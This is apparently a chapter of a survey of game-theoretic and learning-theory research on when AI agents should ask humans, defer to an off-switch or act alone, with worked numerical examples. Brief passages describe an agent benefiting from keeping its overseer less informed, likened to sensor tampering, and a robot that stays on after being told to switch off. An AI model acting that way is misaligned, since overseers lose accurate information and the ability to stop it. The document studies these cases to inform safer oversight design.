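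Much of the difficulty so far arises because the human and the agent can't tell each other what they have seen. Garber and colleagues therefore add a round of messages before anyone acts. Sending a message carries no penalty, and each party has a limited number of messages to choose from. Adding possible messages can't lower the best payoff, because the two don't have to use them.

In the file-deletion game, either party can convey everything it knows by sending one of two possible messages. If the human says which version she has, the agent can run the script when it will work and discard it otherwise. If the agent says which kind of script it has, the human can make the same decisions herself. Performance is 2 in both cases.

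This is an instance of their Corollary 5.6. As shown earlier, if the human can tell the agent everything she has seen, the agent never needs to leave the decision to her. Conversely, if the agent can tell the human everything it has seen, some optimal pair of policies has it always leave the decision to her. When both can report everything, an agent that consults the human and then decides for itself performs as well as one that reports what it has seen and lets her decide. The consulting agent still depends on the human, because without her message its performance would fall back to 0.5.

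A channel too small for a full report can reduce deference. Suppose the agent has one of three scripts, X, Y or Z, and the human has one of four computers, with all twelve combinations equally likely.

| | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Computer 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the agent can't send a message, it should always ask. The human then approves only on computer 4, so the payoff is 60/12 = 5. Running Z without asking would lower the payoff slightly, to 59/12.

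If the agent can send one of two messages, it should use one for X and the other for Y. The human then approves X on computers 1 and 4, and Y on computers 2 and 4. That leaves no message for Z, so the agent runs it without asking, for a total payoff of 79/12, or about 6.6. The agent could keep asking about Z by using the same message as for Y, but the human would then wrongly approve Z on computer 2 and wrongly refuse it on computer 3, lowering the payoff to 78/12.

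With three messages, the agent can name the script, always let the human decide, and earn 83/12. As the number of available messages grows, the agent defers in 100 percent of cases, then 67 percent, then 100 percent again.

This table adapts an example from Garber and colleagues. In their original, the entry for script Z on computer 3 is 2 instead of 3, so the two plans with two messages tie at 78/12. With 3, running Z without asking is strictly better, and the example supports their claim. They point out that deference can fall much further than this if the scripts that the messages distinguish are rare.

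Limiting what the human can say can also make the agent ask less. In another of their games, a wrong action loses 30, and without messages the agent drops the plan after four of its five possible observations. It asks in 20 percent of cases and the payoff is 1. If the human can first send one of two messages, the agent asks in 40 percent of cases and the payoff rises to 1.3. Her message gives the agent only part of the information it needs, but helps it recognise more cases where asking is worthwhile.

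### A human who doesn't take the hint

The results so far assume that the human infers what the agent's decision to ask implies. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores that decision and approves whenever acting looks good based only on her own observation. They consider this more realistic, citing experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps deep about each other.

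Giving the agent more information still can't lower the best payoff with such a human. Her decisions don't depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can treat her as part of its environment, and Blackwell's theorem for a single decision-maker applies. But giving the human more information can lower the best payoff, as in a game with three equally likely computers and two equally likely scripts.

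| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Computer 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Computer 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the human can tell only whether she has computer 3. If she doesn't, a script is worth 0.25 on average, so she approves. The agent asks about script A and drops script B, which gives (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

Learning exactly which computer she has makes her worse off. She then refuses on computer 2, where a script is worth −0.5 on average, and approves only on computer 1. The agent's best plan is therefore to ask about both scripts, for a payoff of 2/6 = 1/3.

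The loss occurs because she ignores the hint. If she realised that the agent asks only about script A, she would approve on computer 2 and the payoff would stay at 1/2. But if she won't realise this, the agent has a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues compare this to an AI tampering with a person's sensors.

A misunderstood request can be much more costly, as a warehouse example from Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, illustrates. A robot arm proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. It can detect whether the shelf's bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. Fetching the item is worth 430 to her on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it isn't, so the plan seems to be worth

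0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

Suppose the robot finds that the bracket is failing. Asking costs 100, and an operator who doesn't take the question as a warning would approve, because her expected payoff from approving is 49, which is more than zero. The robot foresees this and goes ahead without asking, for an expected loss of 840. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she would stop it, and they would lose only the 100 for asking.

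The robot in the model is also unsure about the operator, and assigns equal probability to her caring about accidents this much and to her wanting the item fetched either way. Even so, if she reads the question correctly, asking about a failing bracket is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 more than acting without asking.

An operator who ignores the hint stops the robot only if she already puts the chance of danger above 430/1270, or about 34 percent. Once she understands what a question means, her initial estimate no longer matters. The robot should then ask about any danger it finds, however rare such dangers are, if the chance that she would object is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, for example by keeping them infrequent enough to be informative.

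### How hard it is to find the best arrangement

The small games above have so few policies that one can check them all, but Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal pair of policies is NP-hard in general.

They prove this by turning max-cut, a known hard problem, into an off-switch game. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the game, the human and the agent each see one point, chosen at random. Acting brings a reward if a link joins their two points and a huge penalty if they see the same point.

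To avoid the penalty, the agent asks only when its point is in one group, and the human approves only when hers is in the other. With suitable payoffs, their expected payoff equals the number of links between the groups. A fast method for finding the best policies would therefore also solve max-cut.

The pair of policies is easiest to compute if the human ignores the hint in the agent's question, because one can work out her decisions from her own observations and then find the agent's best response. However, this pair can do worse when she becomes better informed.

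### Decisions that repeat

Garber and colleagues study a single decision, whereas *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of decisions in which asking and overseeing can carry penalties. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can correct the agent only if it asks and she oversees.

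An experiment tested this in a simulated grid where the agent's fixed route runs through lava. The simulated human doesn't know the goal, and when she intervenes she picks at random among the moves that avoid lava. Through separate trial and error, the agent learned to ask near lava and the human learned to oversee there. Together they reached the goal without entering the lava.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions on the human's and the agent's incentives, an agent that benefits from acting alone more often can't make the human worse off by doing so. The human and the agent don't need identical payoffs, as they do in the off-switch game. But in this model both can see the full state, so the result doesn't cover an agent that has noticed a danger the human can't see.

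Tong combines repeated decisions with private knowledge on both sides. The operator in the warehouse may eventually learn to distrust the robot's proposals, but only by seeing accidents happen. In the original example she learns quickly, because a failing bracket causes a visible accident 90 percent of the time and a sound one never does.

Learning can also be slow. Suppose she starts only 10 percent sure that the shelf is dangerous, and accidents happen in 20 percent of retrievals from a dangerous shelf and 10 percent of those from a safe one. If the average payoffs are the same as before, Tong's formula implies that she will need between 34 and 50 retrievals on average before she begins stopping the robot. The formula divides the change in her log-odds (the logarithm of the odds she gives to danger) by the average amount each retrieval adds to them.

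The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to approve. In Tong's model, she takes the question into account only from the next round on, so the first question leaves the robot worse off in the round when it asks. If the robot values each round at 90 percent of the one before, asking whenever there is a danger is better than never asking as long as the chance that she would object is above about 13 percent. That threshold would be 12 percent if she understood at once.

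Tong compares this strategy only with a robot that always acts, and doesn't identify the best strategy. Tong also assumes that one round's action doesn't change the situation in the next, so the model doesn't cover a robot whose mistake leaves the aisle blocked.

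## What asking costs and how the need for it can shrink

Most of the results so far leave out the burden of asking. A question takes someone's time and attention and may delay the task, so asking is worthwhile only when its decision value outweighs that burden.

This test gives different answers for two versions of the hotel example. Asking Harriet first gains 8 when the booking may be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, but only 0.5 when the range is −10 to 90. If each interruption reduces her payoff by 1, Robbie should ask in the first case, for a net gain of 7, and book without asking in the second. She would approve nine out of ten bookings of the second kind, so asking ten questions would reduce her total payoff by 10 to prevent one bad booking that would have reduced it by about 5.

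An agent that chooses when to ask still does at least as well in expectation as V-alone, because it can choose not to ask. Good's theorem no longer applies to an agent that must ask every time, which would get 39.5 instead of 40 in the second version of the example. If human input is redundant or never changes the decision, asking is as good as not asking only if asking itself doesn't lower the payoff.

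### How a small cost can remove the reason to defer

The off-switch game assumes that there is only one decision, that the human is rational and that asking her doesn't burden her. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) change these assumptions one at a time to test whether the robot would still let her switch it off. They imagine a household robot that asks for permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but would demand so much attention that it would be practically useless. The best robot will therefore sometimes act without giving her a chance to stop it, even when it is uncertain of the action's value.

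Even a small cost can stop the robot from asking. In one of the earlier examples with a rational human, the robot gained only 0.083 by waiting, although its action had almost a one in six chance of doing harm. If asking cost 0.1, the robot would act without asking. A robot that has already learned everything it can about what the human wants gains nothing by asking, so any cost at all would stop it from doing so.

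The burden of frequent questions also limits one remedy for human error. People find long plans hard to judge, so a designer might have the robot ask about one small step at a time. Freedman and Gleave point out that the number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

When there are many rounds, a refusal can also lose a lot of value. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1, but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to switch off. If it obeyed, it would lose 99 chances to take the good action, so its best policy is to stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next. Freedman and Gleave solve this problem by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off". An order to switch off then implies that the human doesn't want the other action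 either, so the robot has no reason to resist.

In a comment on the post, Gleave says he would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. Calibration is important because a poorly calibrated assistant can skip questions worth asking. If Robbie estimates that the hotel is worth −10 to 90 when the evidence supports only −40 to 60, it will value a question at 0.5 instead of 8, and will skip it to avoid losing 1 by asking.

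### When many agents share one person's attention

The burden of a question also depends on what else the person has to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents working for one person at the same time. Each agent's task lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager would accept. The agent can search old records for it, ask the manager, or do other work that doesn't depend on it. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

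The model has separate costs for each period a task remains unfinished, each search, each interruption and each answer. An agent may keep searching after it has asked and withdraw the question if it finds the information first. In that case it incurs the cost of the interruption but not of the answer.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the information is there, and that each search finds it half the time if it is. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success, but after five failures the next has about 2 percent. An agent with no other work should therefore ask after a certain number of failed searches. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a period of delay and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The agent should ask at once if an interruption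 costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

Having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask sooner. Suppose an interruption costs 1, there is a 50 percent chance that the records contain the information, and a single search will settle whether they do. With no other work, the expected total cost is 3.1 if the agent searches first and 3.3 if it asks first. With one period of other work, asking first has the lower expected cost, 3.55 compared with 3.6, because the manager may answer while the agent is working. The extra work raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't judge agents solely by how rarely they ask.

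When several agents have questions, which one the manager should answer first depends on all the tasks in the queue. In another of their examples, the manager is always available, and an agent's search either finds the information on the first attempt or never will. Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and its search has a 75 percent chance of success. Task B costs 1 per period, and its search has a 10 percent chance. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If there is also a task C, which costs 0.5 per period and which only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first, which lowers the expected total from 7.65 to 7.36. While the manager deals with B, the agent on task A will probably find its own answer, and the manager will then be free for C. A priority score calculated for each task separately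 therefore can't give the best order in both cases.

The exact solution is hard to compute for more than a few tasks, so Wang and colleagues estimate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. If neither task in a pair can proceed without the manager, the extra cost is the smaller of their two delay costs divided by the chance that the manager is available. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the manager is available half the time, the extra cost is 2. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that adds up these pairwise costs came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average.

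Agents in this model can't finish a task by guessing, so the results apply to when an agent should ask for information it needs, not to whether it needs that information. Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct and that agents have good estimates of their chances of finding the information.

### Asking when help would improve the result

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, argue that the decision to ask should depend on both the agent and its helper. In the earlier example of the two doctors, the agent is only 60 percent sure of its diagnosis on a hard scan, whichever doctor is on duty. It should ask the doctor who examines patients but not the one who copies the agent's notes. A simple rule of asking whenever the agent isn't confident would treat both doctors the same.

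Kiyani and colleagues define the *value of support* as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output, given the case and the agent's own first answer. The *missed-support error* is the share of cases where help would have improved the output but the agent acted alone. The designer sets a limit on this error, and the agent should ask as rarely as possible while staying within it. They prove that the best rule is to ask whenever the value of support is above a threshold, choosing at random in cases exactly at the threshold if necessary.

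In the scan example, the doctor who examines patients would correct the agent in 28 percent of hard cases and make no difference in easy ones. To miss no more than 10 percent of the cases where she would help, the agent must ask her about 90 percent of the hard scans and none of the easy ones, which is 45 percent of all patients. If it chose patients at random, it would have to ask her about 90 percent of all patients.

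The value of support can be higher than the decision value. For tasks with a right answer, Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting the cases where help turns a wrong answer into a right one, without subtracting those where it does the reverse. By this measure, a helper who did as much harm as good would still seem valuable. On hard scans, the doctor corrects the agent in 28 percent of cases but misleads it in 18 percent, so the real gain is 10 percentage points instead of 28.

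An agent usually has to estimate the value of help from experience, and it learns whether help would have mattered only when it asks. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose therefore asks with a small fixed probability even when help seems unlikely to matter, and adjusts its threshold for asking based on the results. Its query rate can't fall below that probability.

### Regret and the query rate

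When decisions repeat, an agent can reuse answers it has already received. Researchers study this with a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that shows the agent what the mentor would do in the current situation. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's expected total payoff minus the agent's own. Some researchers compare the agent with the best possible policy instead.

The agent matches the mentor in the long run if its average regret per decision approaches zero as the number of decisions, T, grows. Its total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T. Similarly, the query rate approaches zero if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. An agent that asks √T questions would ask 100 in 10,000 decisions (1 percent) and 1,000 in a million (0.1 percent).

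An agent that meets both conditions consults a human mentor at first but eventually acts almost entirely alone, performing about as well as if the mentor had made every decision. That level of performance is V-defer, which may be well below V-pooled. The agent may never stop asking completely. Removing the mentor because questions have become rare would leave the agent without help in the unfamiliar situations where it still asks.

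### Irreversible mistakes

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a simple example to show why some agents can't learn by trial and error. An agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 every time. The other leads to a *trap*, a state in which the agent gets no reward forever, whatever it does. The agent can't tell which action is which.

Over 1,000 rounds, an agent without a mentor can expect to earn 500, because its first choice has a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing, whatever it does afterward. No learning method can improve on this. An agent with a mentor can ask once, repeat the answer for the other 999 rounds and earn the full 1,000.

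If the bad action instead wastes only one round, the agent can try one action, switch if it gets nothing, and expect to earn 999.5 without help. Asking now adds only 0.5 to the expected reward, compared with 500 when the mistake was irreversible, so if each question reduced the reward by 1, the agent would do better to experiment.

Most learning theory avoids the problem of traps by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone resets it from time to time. Other work measures regret only from the state the agent has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in a trap performs perfectly by that standard, because every choice there is equally bad. According to Kosoy, methods that explore at random eventually fall into every trap they encounter.

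### Learning which actions are safe

Kosoy's agent can act itself or hand the decision to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. Under every hypothesis, the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking a best action.

The agent drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable. At regular intervals, it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, since the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor decide and learns from what happens.

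Kosoy proves limits on the agent's total regret and on the number of decisions it delegates. Both limits grow with how far ahead the agent plans. If its planning horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the limit on regret grows by a factor of about 1,000 and the limit on delegated decisions by a factor of about 10.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than its advisor. Even an advisor who chooses at random among the safe actions is good enough. The agent should ask such an advisor only some of the time, because it would never improve if it always deferred and might fall into a trap if it never asked. However, the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and its regret bounds get worse as the number of hypotheses grows.

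### An agent that prepares for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible models of the world. Their agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case performance across the selected models.

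An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it relies on a mentor to show it better options. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It asks if that value exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero.

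Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the first more than half the time.

Those two results concern performance from whatever situation the agent has reached, so they don't rule out an early disaster. A third theorem deals with events that have never happened before. For any such event, say a fire in the laboratory, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Until a fire breaks out, observations can't distinguish this model from the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its pessimistic set, and any action that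 starts a fire has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else or ask the mentor.

The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the model in which the event ruins everything. If w is one in a thousand, β must be 99.999 percent to keep the risk down to 1 percent.

Designers don't have to think of the event in advance, but the agent's models must be rich enough to detect it. The agent is equally cautious about welcome events that have never happened before. The protection ends once the mentor has caused the event. Cohen and Hutter don't show how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and they acknowledge that nobody could compute its decisions except with a very simple set of models.

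### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Another approach relies on the similarity between situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. A low average risk isn't enough, since a risk of 0.1 percent per round leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The paper therefore requires the total difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

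The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only what the mentor would do. It can reuse an answer because of an assumption called *local generalization*. Let x be the current situation and x′ an earlier one. The assumption is that, in situation x,

|payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. What was safe in one situation is therefore nearly as safe in a similar one.

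Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that rarely asks may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90 percent of the sections. If L is 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent will guess wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it about a 0.001 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

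The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, such as the rules that brake when the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which the policies in a class can produce every combination of two actions. For the braking rules it is 1, because none of them would brake for the farther of two cars and not for the nearer. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose their order, the proof needs a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

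The algorithm has two parts. The first limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It gives each candidate policy a weight, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weight of policies that predicted the wrong action. It then proposes an action based on the weights. To limit how dangerous each mistake is, the second part looks for the situation most similar to the current one in which the mentor took the proposed action, and asks for help if even that one is too different.

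An agent can avoid catastrophe without accomplishing anything, like a car that never leaves the garage. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently affect what happens next. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, gets no resets and may never see the same situation twice, yet both its average regret and its query rate approach zero.

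The proof splits regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation and the loss from ending up in worse situations. A mistake in a familiar situation only slightly changes where the agent is likely to end up, but ending up in a worse situation can increase regret by up to 1 in every later round. Total regret is therefore at most about T times the total risk in the catastrophe model. That risk approaches zero as T grows, so the average regret does too.

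The decline can be extremely slow. The limit on the query rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The table illustrates this, ignoring constant factors.

| Number of features | Query rate over a million decisions | Decisions needed for a 10% query rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

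These are worst-case limits, and an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. The decline is slow because the agent's questions have to cover the whole space of situations, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting a set of examples in advance could considerably reduce the number of questions.

### How far the assumptions hold

An agent that copies a mentor inherits the mentor's faults. Plaut and colleagues don't require a perfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will be about as safe as its mentor. They suggest that if nobody can do a high-stakes task safely, it may be better not to use AI for it. Kosoy's agent can improve on a mediocre advisor, but a single trap that the advisor doesn't know about invalidates the proof.

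Cohen and Hutter observe that a person might never stumble into a certain disaster on her own but still fail to recognise a plan that leads to it. Their mentor therefore chooses the action herself, whereas the human in the off-switch game judges what the robot proposes. A mentor who is competent in Cohen and Hutter's sense could still be a poor judge of an agent's plans.

The mentor must also be available. The learning results assume that she answers immediately, without the kind of queue Wang and colleagues describe. But even a low query rate for each agent can be too much for one person. If 1,000 agents share a mentor and each asks about 1 percent of its decisions, she gets ten questions in the time each agent takes to make one decision.

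All three approaches also need the truth to be among the possibilities the agent considers. Kosoy's list must contain the real world and advisor, Cohen and Hutter's must contain the real world and mentor, and the class that Plaut and colleagues' algorithms start with must include the mentor's policy. Robbie's model of Harriet left out noise, so her sensible order looked like a mistake. An agent with a similar gap could become confident in the wrong policy and stop asking too soon. A larger class makes this less likely but usually takes more questions to learn.

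Similarity may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only the sizes would wrongly treat the two cases as alike. The agent must measure exactly how far a new situation is from those it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know the value of L or how to describe every situation. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will not ask its mentor for help.

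## Measuring whether people still add anything to AI decisions

In the examples so far we knew all the probabilities, so we could calculate what a human's input was worth. A hospital has only records of past cases, showing the information available to the AI, what the doctor decided and what happened to the patient. It can use these records to test whether its doctors' decisions still add anything to the AI's judgment. Researchers have also run experiments that compare people, AI systems and combinations of the two.

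### A test for redundant predictions

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops a test that doesn't require a model of how the expert thinks. Let X be the information available to an algorithm, Y the outcome, and Ŷ the expert's prediction. The test's hypothesis is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. This is the earlier redundancy condition, with a recorded prediction in place of everything the human observed and one measured outcome in place of the whole state.

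The test uses pairs of cases that look the same to the algorithm. Suppose two patients have identical X, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If she knows nothing useful beyond X, it is a matter of chance which of them she admitted, so exchanging her two decisions is as likely to improve her record as to worsen it. If she does know something more, the exchange will usually make her record worse. The procedure has four steps:

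1. Choose pairs of cases whose X is identical or as similar as possible, using each case only once.
2. Count the expert's errors in these cases.
3. Flip a coin for each pair, swap the two predictions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is the share of these swapped data sets with fewer errors than the real one, with ties broken at random.

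A small p-value means that an expert without extra information would rarely have done so well by luck.

When predictions and outcomes are both yes or no, most pairs have no effect on the result. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two predictions differ and the two outcomes also differ, which means the expert was either right about both or wrong about both. Swapping two correct predictions always creates one missed case and one false alarm, so the result doesn't depend on which kind of error is worse.

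If identical pairs are scarce, the test has to use similar ones, and the expert may then treat two cases differently just because X differs. This can make the test reject the hypothesis too often. Alur and colleagues show that the mismatch adds at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L to the false positive rate, where L is the number of pairs and ε is the furthest any pair departs from a fair coin flip. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.001, a test designed for a false positive rate of 5 percent could have a rate of almost 15 percent.

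### Doctors in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure, rates such patients on nine characteristics, including pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to be readmitted in that time.

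| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were less accurate than either rule based on the score, mainly because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission. But the test gave strong evidence that they knew something the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only 2 (p < 0.001). This may be because doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and the patient's record may not mention them.

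No algorithm restricted to those nine characteristics could capture everything the doctors knew. An AI that read the full medical record would need a new test, with the full record as X. X can also be a particular AI's prediction, in which case the test checks whether people add anything to that prediction. Either way, the test can detect extra information without showing that it would change many decisions. In the hospital data, only 44 of the 1,000 pairs could affect the result.

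### When the test finds nothing

Failing to reject redundancy doesn't prove that the human's input is redundant. With only 100 pairs from the same hospitals, 5 swaps would have worsened the doctors' record and 1 would have improved it. The p-value was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so someone who stopped there might have concluded that the doctors had nothing to add. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not scale well to data with many features, because close matches become hard to find. Many modern AI systems work with such data, including images and long documents.

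The test also uses only the expert's predictions, which may not reflect everything she knows. If a cautious doctor admitted every patient, her predictions would all be the same, so swapping them could not change her record, even if she knew exactly who was in danger. The test would also miss a doctor who was reliably wrong, because swapping her predictions would improve her record, even though an agent could do very well by reversing them.

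The test also doesn't cover knowledge that has no bearing on the measured outcome. A patient's wish to be treated at home may not help predict whether she will bleed again, but it does affect which decision is best for her. Alur and colleagues warn against reading the test's results as a recommendation to automate a task.

Rejecting redundancy shows that the expert's predictions contain extra information, but someone still has to find a way to use it. The test also assumes that her decision doesn't change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change outcomes. It tests whether their actions are independent of students' later results, given the college's administrative data. This independence must fail if advisers use private knowledge to decide whom to help, but it could also fail if they chose students at random and their help worked.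 A rejection alone therefore doesn't prove that they chose well.

### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

A positive result suggests asking people about the cases the algorithm can't tell apart. The method in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups inputs that predictive algorithms can't distinguish, then checks whether human judgment separates the cases within a group.

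Suppose the best available model can't tell the 100 patients in a group apart and gives each a 30 percent chance of having a disease. A doctor flags 40 of them, and 24 of those turn out to be ill, compared with 6 of the other 60. The model should then use her opinion and predict 60 percent for the patients she flags and 10 percent for the rest. In another group, her flags might be no better than chance, and the model should ignore them. The model is a consulting agent because it takes her opinion as input and makes the final prediction itself, but it consults her only about certain groups.

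Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that their method improves on any feasible algorithm's predictions. In their data, algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgment still improved predictions in some cases, and one could identify those cases in advance.

A related paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), defines what counts as indistinguishable relative to a chosen class of models, such as those a hospital could realistically run. Under this definition, human input can look valuable even when the data already contain the same information, because no model in the class can extract it. An example is the radiologist who pointed out a faint shadow on the agent's own scan.

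### What experiments with people and AI compare

Tests on past records can show that people have useful information, while experiments show how well a particular arrangement uses it. The best-known summary of such experiments, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 106 studies. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites its finding that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both people alone and AI alone in only 30 percent of cases. The studies run only to mid-2023, so they predate current models.

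People may still have had something to add in the other 70 percent, because the meta-analysis compares each combination with the better of the two parties, which is sometimes the human. Suppose an AI is right 60 percent of the time, a person 80 percent, and the two together 78 percent. The combination counts as a failure, yet removing the person would lower accuracy by 18 points.

What an experiment measures also depends on who makes the final decision. It measures V-defer if a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, V-consult if software weighs the person's answer before deciding, and V-select if each case goes to either the person or the software. A disappointing V-defer may only mean that people use the AI's advice badly. All the measured values can also fall short of the ideal ones defined earlier, because real people and software don't make perfect use of the information they have.

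### Counting the same evidence twice

Good's theorem implies that an ideal decision-maker can't expect to lose from free advice. If people do worse after seeing an AI's answer, they must be misusing it or making less effort because they have it. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that AI has had too much influence on sentencing decisions and that some doctors have paid it too little attention.

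Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI advice into the value of the information it adds and a penalty for how people use the advice. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than that value. One source of the penalty is correlation neglect, in which people count shared evidence twice.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a disease. She has a test that is right 75 percent of the time and her own examination, which is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, she should trust the examination, because its odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the test's are only 3 to 1. Her diagnosis therefore always matches the examination, so she is right 80 percent of the time.

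Now an AI that has seen only the test result gives her its diagnosis. If she treats the diagnosis as new evidence, she counts the test twice, and its apparent odds rise to 9 to 1. She then follows the test whenever it disagrees with her examination, and her accuracy falls to 75 percent.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% |
| Doctor without the AI's diagnosis | 80% |
| Doctor after seeing the AI's diagnosis | 75% |
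| AI after hearing the doctor's unaided diagnosis | 80% |

The doctor's unaided diagnosis would have raised the AI's accuracy by 5 points. But researchers who compared only the first and third rows would find a tie and might conclude that she was unnecessary.

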